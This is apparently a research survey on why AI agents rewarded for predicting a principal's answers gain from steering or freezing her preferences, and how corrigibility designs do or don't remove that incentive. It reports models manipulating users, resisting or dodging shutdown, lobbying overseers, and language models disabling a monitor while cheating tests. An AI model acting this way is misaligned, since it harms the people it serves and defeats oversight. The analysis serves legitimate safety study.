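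An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a node if influencing that node is a means of raising its utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the node, to a utility. The travel example has such a path:

decision → answer → score

The arrow from the answer to the score has to stay, because the score would not reward accuracy without it. The incentive to steer therefore depends on the arrow from the decision to the answer. If someone else presents the options in fixed wording, that arrow disappears, and the agent can raise its score only by forecasting better.

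The formal definition compares the agent's expected score under its best decision with the score it would get if that decision stayed the same but the node took the value it would have had under a different decision. With the figures from the earlier two-option case, the traveller chooses the train with probability 56% if left alone and 95% if steered. If steering carries no penalty, the agent does best to steer her and forecast 95%, for an expected score of −0.286 bits. If it kept that forecast but she answered as though nobody had steered her, the expected score would be −1.943 bits. The agent's higher score depends on its control over her answer, so it has a control incentive.

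The agent would also gain if her wish were more one-sided, but in this diagram it cannot influence her wish, so it has no control incentive over it. If the agent advises her on many trips and its advice alters her tastes, the diagram needs an arrow from the decision to the wish. This creates a second path to the score and gives the agent a control incentive over her wish. Everitt and colleagues' recommender has this kind of incentive over its users' opinions. They suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), applied a similar criterion to a question-answering system that could influence the world through its answers.

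A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether the agent can influence one person in a hundred or nearly everybody, and a path means only that some set of numerical values would produce the incentive. Whoever draws the diagram must also know what causes what. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of these relationships follow from the design of the agent and its objective, but the effect of a preset option on a particular traveller does not.

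### Removing the payoff for steering

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The model must predict what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them. One way to do this is to train it on posts offered individually.

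Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To compute it, designers choose a default action, estimate how the delicate part would have developed under that default, and evaluate the agent's real action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

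In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. With a path-specific objective, the agent's reward is computed as if the person were still on the path, where the short way gives no reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by moving the person, and it takes the long way. It still responds to the person's position, and takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident.

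For the travel agent, the delicate part is the principal's answer. The score compares the forecast with the answer she would have given to a neutral list of options. The best forecast is then 56%, and its expected score is −0.990 bits whether or not the agent steers her.

To set this up, the designers must identify the delicate part and decide what counts as neutral, which is difficult even for a list of two options, since one has to come first. They must also estimate an answer that the principal never gives. Farquhar and colleagues offer three methods: simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part changes by itself, or hold it at its present value. Whichever method they use, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back.

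For a single decision, designers can estimate the neutral answer by experiment, such as by giving some travellers a list that the agent did not write. Over several decisions, experiments alone cannot separate the effects that should count from those that should not, because a traveller's answers affect the trip and the trip affects her later answers. Designers then need a simulation or further assumptions. A poor estimate still removes the incentive to shape answers if the estimate is independent of the agent's action, but the agent then learns to forecast the wrong answers.

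Even if a good estimate removes the agent's reason to change people, the agent can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability, which means that behaviour not aimed at the delicate part rarely harms it. They say stability is hard to prove, and in their recommender simulation, preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. The travel agent could fail this condition by presetting a train ticket just to avoid asking.

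### When the person who judges also changes

These methods avoid the question of which preferences an agent should serve when preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, address it directly. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both the state of the world and θ:

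(s, θ) and action a → (s′, θ′)

One step can therefore have several values. A flight may suit a traveller today but displease her after a year of train journeys. If no policy is best according to every version the person could become, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Full knowledge of θ does not resolve this, because someone still has to decide which version's judgement counts.

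In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Bob values each showing at −100 when he is his ordinary self and at +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and there are three steps.

If each step is judged by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats doing nothing. The objective rewards the system for changing his preferences because Bob gives higher scores once he is converted. Judging every step by his initial preferences removes this incentive if he starts as his ordinary self, because ordinary Bob gives the same plan −300. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, his initial preferences give it +300, and the system would convert him again if he returned to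 his ordinary self by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, because the system entrenches earlier preferences even if the person might legitimately have changed his mind.

Judging an agent by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10.

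Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Bob over three steps, with the values given above.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob starts as his ordinary self | Bob starts converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
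| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Shows him theories once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, with no weight on later steps | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
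| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The two objectives that leave Bob alone in both cases do so by making the system useless to him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between insisting on benefits that every version of a person would accept, which may leave nothing for the system to do, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks getting it wrong. Designers can't make that decision from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable.

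The trade-off also affects the earlier remedies. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with the natural shifts reward, and using a frozen model of the user amounts to judging by initial preferences. Neither remedy gives the agent a direct reason to control what the person wants, but both can still favour plans that change it. Derek's assistant gains nothing from his dislike of poetry, which is a by-product of a plan that scores well by his old ambition. The definition of a control incentive excludes such side effects. Carroll and colleagues' broader test is whether every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the agent did nothing.

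Limiting how far ahead the agent looks helps only with some kinds of influence. Under real-time reward, converting ordinary Bob leaves total reward unchanged over two steps and raises it only from the third, so a shorter horizon removes the incentive. Clickbait raises today's reward but lowers later trust, so only a system that ignores later steps can rank it best. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path criterion to a training method that optimises one step at a time and replaces later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The paper proves that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, but the agent can still gain by manipulating the overseer's approval of the present step. The overseer must also judge each action without seeing its outcome, because the paper's experiments show that multi-step exploits can return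 when approval depends on outcomes. If an overseer approved of a presentation because the traveller's later answers had matched the forecasts, the agent would again have an incentive to change her tastes.

### What an agreement score adds

As the two-option case showed, an agreement score favours predictable answers, whatever those answers are. The models above suggest that the same applies to a person's preferences. This is an inference, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention a related worry, which they credit to Stuart Russell, that recommenders may make their users' preferences more predictable.

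One version of the traveller chooses the train 95% of the time, another chooses the plane 95% of the time, and a third is undecided and chooses each with equal probability. A well-calibrated agent expects a score of −0.286 bits per trip with either of the first two and −1 with the undecided one. Over ten trips, it gains 7.14 bits by turning the undecided traveller into either of the other two.

Now suppose the traveller already prefers trains, and a new job would make her undecided if the agent did nothing. Preventing this for ten trips also gains the agent 7.14 bits, so it has as much to gain from preserving a preference as from changing one. Preserving one may take less effort, since the agent only has to keep offering what the person already likes. If so, an agreement score would lead agents to lock in existing preferences more often than to change them.

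In Bob's case, lock-in came from judging everything by old preferences. An agreement score uses only current answers, but it still rewards the agent for keeping them as they are. This could make the agent's influence harder to detect. If trains are easier to book than planes, an agent rewarded for easily met requests will push everybody towards trains, and an observer will see demand shift that way. An agent rewarded for agreement may keep train travellers on trains and plane travellers on planes, so total demand for each barely changes. The observer would have to check whether the agent's users change their minds less often than similar people who do not use it.

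A theorem by Carroll and colleagues supports the claim that the agent has an incentive to change the person. It considers a person with two versions and an action that moves her permanently from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the move, real-time reward creates an incentive to influence her once the horizon is long enough. Suppose each version's reward is the expected logarithmic score and the agent chooses from a finite list of forecasts. The average is then −1 for the undecided traveller and −0.286 for the settled one, so the condition holds.

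Scoring the forecasts against a frozen model of her removes this gain. But if the agent also acts on its forecasts, it would still be booking trains for her years later, even if she had come to prefer flying, and its score would show no errors.

### A penalty on uncertainty

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a similar pressure in an agent that is not scored on agreement. People can replace this agent's goals through an input terminal, and a balancing term in its reward compensates it for each change so that it has less reason to resist or encourage one. In Holtman's example, the agent runs a car factory, and its reward includes a penalty when the expected output is too uncertain. The penalty is useful because it encourages the agent to gather information and discourages gambles, but it also gives the agent an incentive to press the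 people around it to become more predictable.

Holtman notes that road safety engineering also makes drivers more predictable, but warns that an agent might apply more pressure than is compatible with human freedom or dignity. As a remedy, Holtman proposes changing the penalty through the terminal. This relies on Holtman's claim that the pressure will affect everything people do that could matter to the agent, except how they use the terminal.

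The proofs support part of that claim by showing that the agent's choices do not depend on who or what controls the signal from the terminal to its processor. The agent plans as if its current goals will never change, so being unable to predict the next update does not put it at a disadvantage. Holtman also states, without proof, that an agent that assumes the signal will stay the same behaves identically to one that learns to predict it.

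However, the proofs concern the digital signal, not the people who produce it. Holtman's model places the physical terminal and its users' minds in the outside world, to which the agent is not indifferent. The people who use the terminal may also work in the factory or buy its cars. If the agent steadies production by making their habits more regular, their instructions may become more regular too.

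One of Holtman's simulations shows that using the terminal can also have consequences the agent cares about. The people update the agent's goals so that it will stop making petrol cars. The balancing term is calculated from an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and the people eventually disable the machinery for petrol cars. A later update postpones that loss, so the agent lobbies the people to delay the update. This happened when one lobbying action could delay the update by 0.4 to 0.8 time steps, but not at the weaker or stronger settings tested. If the agent were also penalised for uncertain output, doubt about when people will use the terminal would become doubt about when they will disable the machinery, which would give the agent a reason to make their use of the terminal more predictable. Holtman did not simulate this case, but it shows that the claim that the terminal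 is exempt from this incentive does not hold in general.

The claim fails more directly for an agent rewarded for predicting its instructions. Such a reward could rely on a sensor inside the physical terminal, and Holtman says a sensor there does not threaten the indifference proof. The agent could then influence what people enter while remaining indifferent, as the proof requires, to who controls the signal in its processor. People could still remove the reward through the terminal, but they would be less likely to do so if the agent had already narrowed what they thought of asking for.

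### Setting limits on preference change

Designers sometimes change people's answers on purpose so that the answers fit a model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward function from people's stated preferences. To do this, it has to assume how people form those preferences, for example by comparing the total reward collected in two pieces of behaviour, or how far each falls short of the best possible. The paper considers influencing people so that their stated preferences fit the assumption. A better fit can make their answers more informative if what they want stays the same, but the fit alone does not show that the answers are more informative, just as the fall in noise did not show it in the two-option case.

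*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' model. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Their model divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values, and adds the person's beliefs. It also separates the AI system's actions from the structure of the interaction that designers and institutions control, such as how options are framed. In the travel example, this would distinguish a preset ticket that the designers built into the booking form from a recommendation the agent chose to make, although the distinction is less clear when the agent words its own questions.

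Instead of choosing one version of the person as the judge, Kanwal and Tran limit which changes a system may cause. One constraint caps the conflict between a person's layers of preference, added up over time:

sum over t of γᵗ × disagreement between layers at t ≤ tolerance

Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which can give later conflicts less weight. Another constraint limits how much the person would regret what happened, judging at the end. The paper is a workshop sketch and leaves open how to measure most of these quantities.

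These two constraints would do little to restrain an agent scored on agreement. A traveller whose wants, goals and values all favour the train has no inner conflict, whether or not the agent brought her to that view. If she sincerely prefers trains at the end, she has nothing to regret. Kanwal and Tran also propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. Such a limit would restrict an agent that converted her to trains. It would restrict an agent that kept her preferences from changing at all only if the shift were measured against how they would have changed without the agent.

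## Whether designs for correctable agents remove the incentive

The remedies considered so far change how a designer scores an agent's forecasts or its effects on people. Corrigibility researchers instead try to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people who correct it. But several of their designs mainly protect the principal's power to redirect or stop the agent, and an agent can respect that power while shaping her everyday answers to make them easier to predict.

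### How learning from people can fail

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes early work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers imagined an AI system that should follow instructions until somebody presses a button, and then shut down cleanly. If the system values only following instructions, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

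A designer can combine the two goals, so that the system is scored on following instructions if nobody has pressed the button and on shutting down if somebody has. The system then has no reason to remove the code that switches its goal after a press, but it gains by causing or preventing a press, depending on which goal would earn it a higher score. Rescaling the goals so that the system expects the same score from both works only briefly, because after any setback it would do better by getting somebody to press the button.

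The MIRI researchers now wish they had called this something like the "preference-learning problem", because a press of the button amounts to one yes-or-no answer about what people want. They list three things that a system might do instead of learning properly:

- It may remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences.
- It may manipulate people, or its own sensors, into "telling it preferences that are easy to satisfy".
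- It may work out at once where its preferences would end up, given everything it expects to observe, and then ignore people who protest that the learning process contains mistakes.

An agent with an agreement score can predict what the principal will say and then manipulate her towards that answer, which may not be an easy one to satisfy. If the agent only predicts and acts, some people will protest. If it has also influenced them to agree with its forecast, nobody protests and the consultation goes ahead, but the answers may contain no more information than if the agent had never asked.

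Rescaling, which is meant to make the agent indifferent between two answers, would not remove its incentive to shape them. An agent scored on whether its predictions match the principal's answers is already indifferent to which answer the principal gives, and it gains from being certain which one that will be.

### Why an uncertain agent listens

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, explain why an agent might want people to be able to stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let her decide. The robot's goal is to maximise U. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and the robot gains from asking by

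min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she does not, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants it. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 6, a gain of 4, because she stops the action whenever it would harm her. The gain falls to 0.5 when the robot is 95% sure that she wants the action, and to 0.1 when it is 99% sure.

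People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. A simpler assumption is that the person slips 20% of the time, as in the earlier two-option case, with "yes" as option A. The table gives the average value to her of three courses of action. In the last column, the robot steers her into saying yes 95% of the time, whatever she wants.

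| Robot's confidence that she wants the action | Acts without asking | Asks and leaves her answer alone | Asks after steering her to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.70 |
| 95% | 9.00 | 7.50 | 8.55 |

At 60% confidence, steering makes the answer useless to the robot. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person's choice does not depend on U, asking her is never better than the best of the other options. A robot that serves her wishes but is unsure of them therefore has a reason not to steer her answers, and an agreement score does not provide that reason.

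This reason disappears as the robot learns. Above 80% confidence, it does better to act without asking. If a rule forces it to ask, it does better to steer her answer once its confidence passes about 83%, because it expects her slips to do more harm than her few corrections would do good. The robot has this incentive even though it is trying to serve her and isn't scored on agreement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer would have to strike. A robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to a person it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain always defers and is too inefficient to be useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a robot that serves the person can gain by disabling its switch when each of them sees only part of the situation.

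Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI makes a broader argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI system has several theories about what its goal should be and believes that people know which is right. If they try to switch it off, letting them do so may be better than acting on a guess. But the system may do better still by staying on, learning the right goal by watching them, and then pursuing it itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. A designer cannot solve the problem by making people's behaviour uninformative, because the system would then have no reason to defer to them.

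Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, disputed this in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an uncertain system would act cautiously and ask permission, and that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning once more evidence is not worth collecting, which can happen before it is certain, and that any learning rule people can now write down would lead it far from human values. They disagree about whether the system can end up wrong in a way that nobody can correct. Both accept that a system that treats its goal as fixed and known has no reason to let people switch it off.

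An agreement score makes such a mistake harder to discover. Normally, a principal would correct an agent that is confident but wrong about what she wants. But if the agent also gains when her answers match its predictions, it has a reason to prevent the answers that would reveal the error.

### Measuring whether answers still matter

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility in 2024 that addresses this directly. It starts from the principal's power, meaning how much better the world suits her when her actions follow from her own values than when they follow from somebody else's:

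power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v stands for her values, d for the outcome when she acts on them, and d′ for the outcome when she acts on other values drawn at random. Both sets of values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones, so the agent cannot raise the measure by changing which values people are likely to hold.

In Harms's example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, she eats better than in the other two cases, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

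The full measure compares the agent's policy, π, with a policy of doing nothing, π₀:

corrigibility(π) = (expected power under π − expected power under π₀) × similarity of her values under π and π₀

The similarity is 1 if the agent leaves the probabilities of her possible values unchanged, and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

This formula does not reward correct predictions. To see how it treats the conduct described earlier, suppose the principal values the option she wants at +1 and the other at −1, the fixed distribution gives the two wishes equal weight, and the agent carries out whatever she answers.

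| Situation | Best expected agreement score (bits) | Information about the wish (bits) | Principal's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −0.990 | 0.268 | 0.6 |
| After a clarifying question | −0.971 | 0.971 | 1.0 |
| Steered to A | −0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-empted with A | −0.529 | 0.177 | 0.3 |

Ranking the four situations by power gives the same order as ranking them by information, with the clarifying question first and steering last. Narrowing the options also lowers power. For example, if there are four options, each worth 1 to people who want it and 0 to everyone else, removing two lowers power from 0.75 to 0.25.

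A reader of the proposal asked why the agent would not manipulate the principal's actions while leaving her values alone, for instance by getting her always to order pizza because pizza is easy to provide. Harms replied that her power would then be zero, since her orders would no longer depend on her values. The table supports this reply, but the reply would not rule out manipulation if a designer kept an agreement score alongside the power measure. Steering reduces power by 0.6 units and raises agreement by 0.703 bits, so the agent would benefit from steering whenever a bit counted for more than about 0.85 units of power.

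The measure is weaker against persuasion that changes the wish itself. Power does not depend on which wishes people actually hold, so only the similarity term can penalise the change. Under one formula Harms suggests for this term, moving the share of people who want A from 60% to 95% gives a similarity of 0.72. An agent would still make the change if doing so raised the first factor by more than about 40%.

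Wei Dai, a longtime participant in discussions of AI alignment, objected that the comparison with doing nothing would discourage the agent from protecting the principal against manipulation by others, perhaps even if she asked for protection. Protecting her would make her values differ from what they would have been without the agent, and it is also unclear what those values would have been. Harms agreed that the similarity term was inadequate, and had already written that the term would discourage harmless influence such as teaching her about the history of philosophy. As a partial remedy, Harms suggested comparing the agent's conduct with doing nothing for a single moment, which would let the agent build her a refuge from outside influence when she asked for one.

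However, a comparison over one moment misses gradual change. If an agent moves the share of people who want A from 60% to 95% in a hundred equal steps, each step lowers the score by less than 0.02%, because its baseline already includes the effects of earlier steps. The measure gives the agent no reason to cause this shift, but an agreement score would.

In 2025 Harms reported a worse flaw, which comes from the minus sign in the definition of power. Suppose the agent can tell what the principal wants without relying on her answer, and can bring about a ruinous outcome worth −10 to everybody. If it always does what she says, her power is 1. If it instead causes ruin whenever her answer matches her wish, and obeys her otherwise, E[v(d)] falls by 5.5 but E[v(d′)] falls by 10, so her measured power rises to 5.5. Real people's answers usually match their wishes, so the agent would usually cause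 ruin.

Harms abandoned the formula but still considers corrigibility a promising goal for AI design. Even before finding the flaw, Harms thought that training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would be safer than training on an approximation of the formula. Dai worried that the examples might mix several ideas of what counts as manipulation, leaving it to luck which one the agent learns. Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in familiar tasks and training the agent to be passive everywhere else. A preset option on a booking form is a hard case for such a collection, because many people would call it a convenience rather than manipulation.

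### Following instructions and checking them

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, expects developers to aim for a simpler goal, an agent that does what its principal means and checks with her before acting on major requests. It would predict the likely results of a request and tell her before carrying it out. Herd considers this less ideal than Harms's goal but closer to how developers already train AI systems.

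Herd notes that an agent trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one, which might interrupt the task. An agent that values the next instruction instead has a reason to resist shutdown, because no instructions could arrive afterwards. Herd provisionally proposes a ranked list of standing orders: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue the current task. Herd calls this a clumsy hack that developers might still try, and says it may also need an order against coercing the principal into giving instructions.

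The proposal does not specify a reward, so whether the agent benefits from a match depends on how developers train the checking. If the agent gets more reward when the principal confirms its interpretation, or merely avoids redoing the work, it has an agreement score. The wording of the check then matters a great deal. "I'll book the train unless you object" works like the default in the earlier two-option case, which made answers more predictable because many people who wanted B left option A in place. Asking the principal openly which option they want would tell the agent far more about their wishes but confirm fewer of its predictions. A developer who judged the agent by how rarely people corrected it would prefer the default wording.

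An order not to coerce the principal would not cover questions whose wording affects her answers, since the wording doesn't force her to do anything. She could order the agent to ask open questions, and an agent that followed instructions faithfully would obey, but she would first have to know that the wording was affecting her answers.

### Accepting changes to a goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts changes. Each action has two parts: what the agent does, called the base action, and a switch, i, that is 1 if the agent accepts any change to its goal that arrives during the action and 0 if it refuses. The transformed reward is

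R(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1(i = 1)

In this formula, s is the present situation and s′ is the next one. Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took base action a and refused all changes. The last term adds a bonus, δ, if the agent accepts changes. The agent maximises this reward for the present action alone.

An example with a robot on a grid shows why an agent stops gaining from preventing changes. The robot earns 32 points for reaching a target, less 5% for every step it takes. To get there, it must cross a tile that has a 90% chance of sending a shutdown request, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the tile. These numbers and a bonus of 8 come from Hudson's experiment. Suppose the direct route takes six steps and the route past the button takes ten.

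| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuses shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Direct route, accepts shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Route past the button, refuses shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Route past the button, accepts shutdown | 19.2 | 27.2 |

The transformed reward scores every action as though the robot could refuse shutdown without losing any reward, so pressing the button only wastes time. The bonus then makes accepting shutdown better than refusing it. Hudson proves that, under suitable conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until the first request for a change arrives, and that no other corrigible goal scores higher on the original goal. One gap is that the transformation does not discourage the agent from blocking requests when it loses no reward by doing so.

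Hudson tested the method by training small networks on this kind of grid. Networks trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two settings where the official shutdown tile was active, about as often as the tile sent a request. Networks trained in other ways accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Some of those could not refuse shutdown, and they learned to press the button that disabled the official tile in 63% and 80% of runs. In a second grid, picking certain fruit usually triggered a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, networks that could not refuse the change picked 0.33 such fruit per run, compared with 1.09 for those trained with the transformation. Agents that could not refuse correction therefore learned to avoid situations in which they would receive it.

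Hudson also gave each of three language models 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating the tests. The prompts told the models to cheat, and warned them that a second model, the monitor, would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. The models were able to disable the monitor, and did so in 73% of cases. A prompt based on the transformation reduced this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. However, this prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the test shows that they followed this instruction, not that they had acquired the transformed goal. They still cheated about as often as before, as intended, because the transformation preserves the original goal.

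That preservation is a problem if the original goal rewards agreement. Hudson defines an update as a change to the agent's goal made through a channel the designers chose. When a traveller tells a booking agent that she prefers the train, her answer is not an update, because the agent learns something about the world but still has the goal of booking what she wants. If steering her answer was the best base action under the original goal, it remains the best under the transformed one, because the bonus for accepting updates is the same whether or not the agent steers her.

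Treating every answer as an update to the agent's goal doesn't solve this either. Hudson's theorem covers goals that depend only on the world outside the agent's own goal. A score that compares the forecast with a record of the answer meets this condition, because the record exists whether or not the agent accepts the answer as its new goal. Under the theorem, the agent therefore keeps its incentive to shape the answer. The theorem would not apply if the score compared the forecast with the new goal itself.

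An agent can gain by predicting even a genuine update. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the principal will send a correction, and the agent's original goal rewards it for forecasting whether she will. The agent gains 0.740 bits by lowering the chance to 2%, for example by presenting its work so that she sees no fault. It would still accept any correction she sent. It would also meet Hudson's definition of corrigibility, which requires that the agent's best actions stay the same when updates can no longer alter its goal. They stay the same here because the agent gains from the predictability of her decision, not from keeping its goal.

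The transformation also makes the agent consider only the present action, but this does not remove the long-term gain from changing her habits, because Q includes all the future reward from the original goal. If steadier habits would earn the agent higher agreement scores for years, an action that steadies them gets a higher value today.

Hudson identifies a related problem within the design. In complex settings, the value Q has to come from a trained predictor, called a critic. If the critic is rewarded for accuracy, it may influence the agent's choice of action to make the result easier to predict. Hudson suggests applying the zero-sum scoring described earlier to two critics. This would remove the critics' incentive to favor one action over another, but it would not remove any reward for agreement in the original goal.

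The transformation does offer one protection. If somebody notices that an agreement score is distorting the principal's answers, the agent will let her remove the score.

### Acting on what the principal wants now

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an agent could avoid manipulation without any special mechanism. The agent would act on its overseer's present preferences, including her preference not to be misled or manipulated. If she pressed the off button, it would switch off because she prefers that, not because it had learned something from the press. The argument from fully updated deference does not apply, because learning more about her would only make the agent more certain that she wants it to stop.

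In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with a given action. Christiano thinks the agent needs no detailed model of the overseer to predict that she would object to manipulation, and that recognising a deceptive plan is easier than inventing one. He reports that Yudkowsky considers this judgement of what is easy too human-centred, and worries that a principle that seemed safe in a weaker system might produce extreme behaviour in a more capable one. Christiano replies that more capable agents should predict the overseer better, and that developers will see how well this works long before the agents become very powerful.

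For such an agent, the overseer's expected disapproval counts against steering her answers, a penalty that an agreement score lacks. But this safeguard depends on the agent using its forecast of her approval only to choose actions, without also being rewarded when the forecast proves right. That reward would give it a reason to make her approval predictable, even though her approval was supposed to restrain it.

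A more serious problem arises even without such a reward. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a series of steps could end in disaster even if the overseer preferred each step when the agent took it. This applies especially when the agent shapes its principal's answers, because each step can change the person who judges the next. Suppose a traveller is 60% likely to choose the train, and a small change to how the agent presents her options raises this by five percentage points. She might well approve, since the change saves her time and fits what she already tends to choose. After seven such changes she is 95% likely to choose the train, and she has approved every one. She might have refused if the agent had described the whole series at the start.

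Christiano's agent has some defence against this, because the overseer also wants to stay informed and make better decisions, and she may already care about how her preferences will develop. Her present preferences can rule out a series of steps if the agent asks whether she would approve of the whole series, but they may not if it considers only the next step. The agent must also recognise that the steps form a series, which is harder when each looks like an ordinary convenience and nobody planned the result.

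## Experiments that train agents and watch for the behaviour

Experiments are needed to show whether a training method teaches an agent to act on an incentive that a theorem has shown to exist. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or because the behaviour is too hard to learn. The three researchers therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training method reveals.

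The tests look for auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data that the learner's own output causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the collision it predicted. The tests concern cases where the designers wanted better predictions, but the learner could instead change the outcome it is predicting.

### A prediction task with a way to cheat

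In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its only goal is to minimise squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number's variance falls to zero at the next step.

Suppose both variances start at 1. Honest predictions have a total expected error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to its error on that number but removes all the error on the second, for a total of 1.25.

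Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. As in the supervised training discussed earlier, each update rewards only accuracy, not any effect on the next step, so it pulls the prediction back towards zero.

Population-based training can fail the test with the same measure of performance as before. It trains many learners side by side and ranks them at regular intervals by their latest performance. It then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 one step earlier now has an easier task, so it tends to rank high and be copied. Failures were more common with large populations, which contain more such outliers, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

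Krueger and colleagues point out that a similar problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, since changing people's preferences is one way to improve the score. It could affect language-model assistants when developers choose between versions. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an assistant on recorded conversations, so that no training update rewards influencing the user's answers. Nine versions ask open questions and predict 60% of answers correctly, as in the earlier two-option case. The tenth happens to present a preset option and predicts 88% correctly. If the developer tests each version on fifty live answers and keeps the most accurate, it will nearly always be the tenth.

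### Learners that give the future no weight

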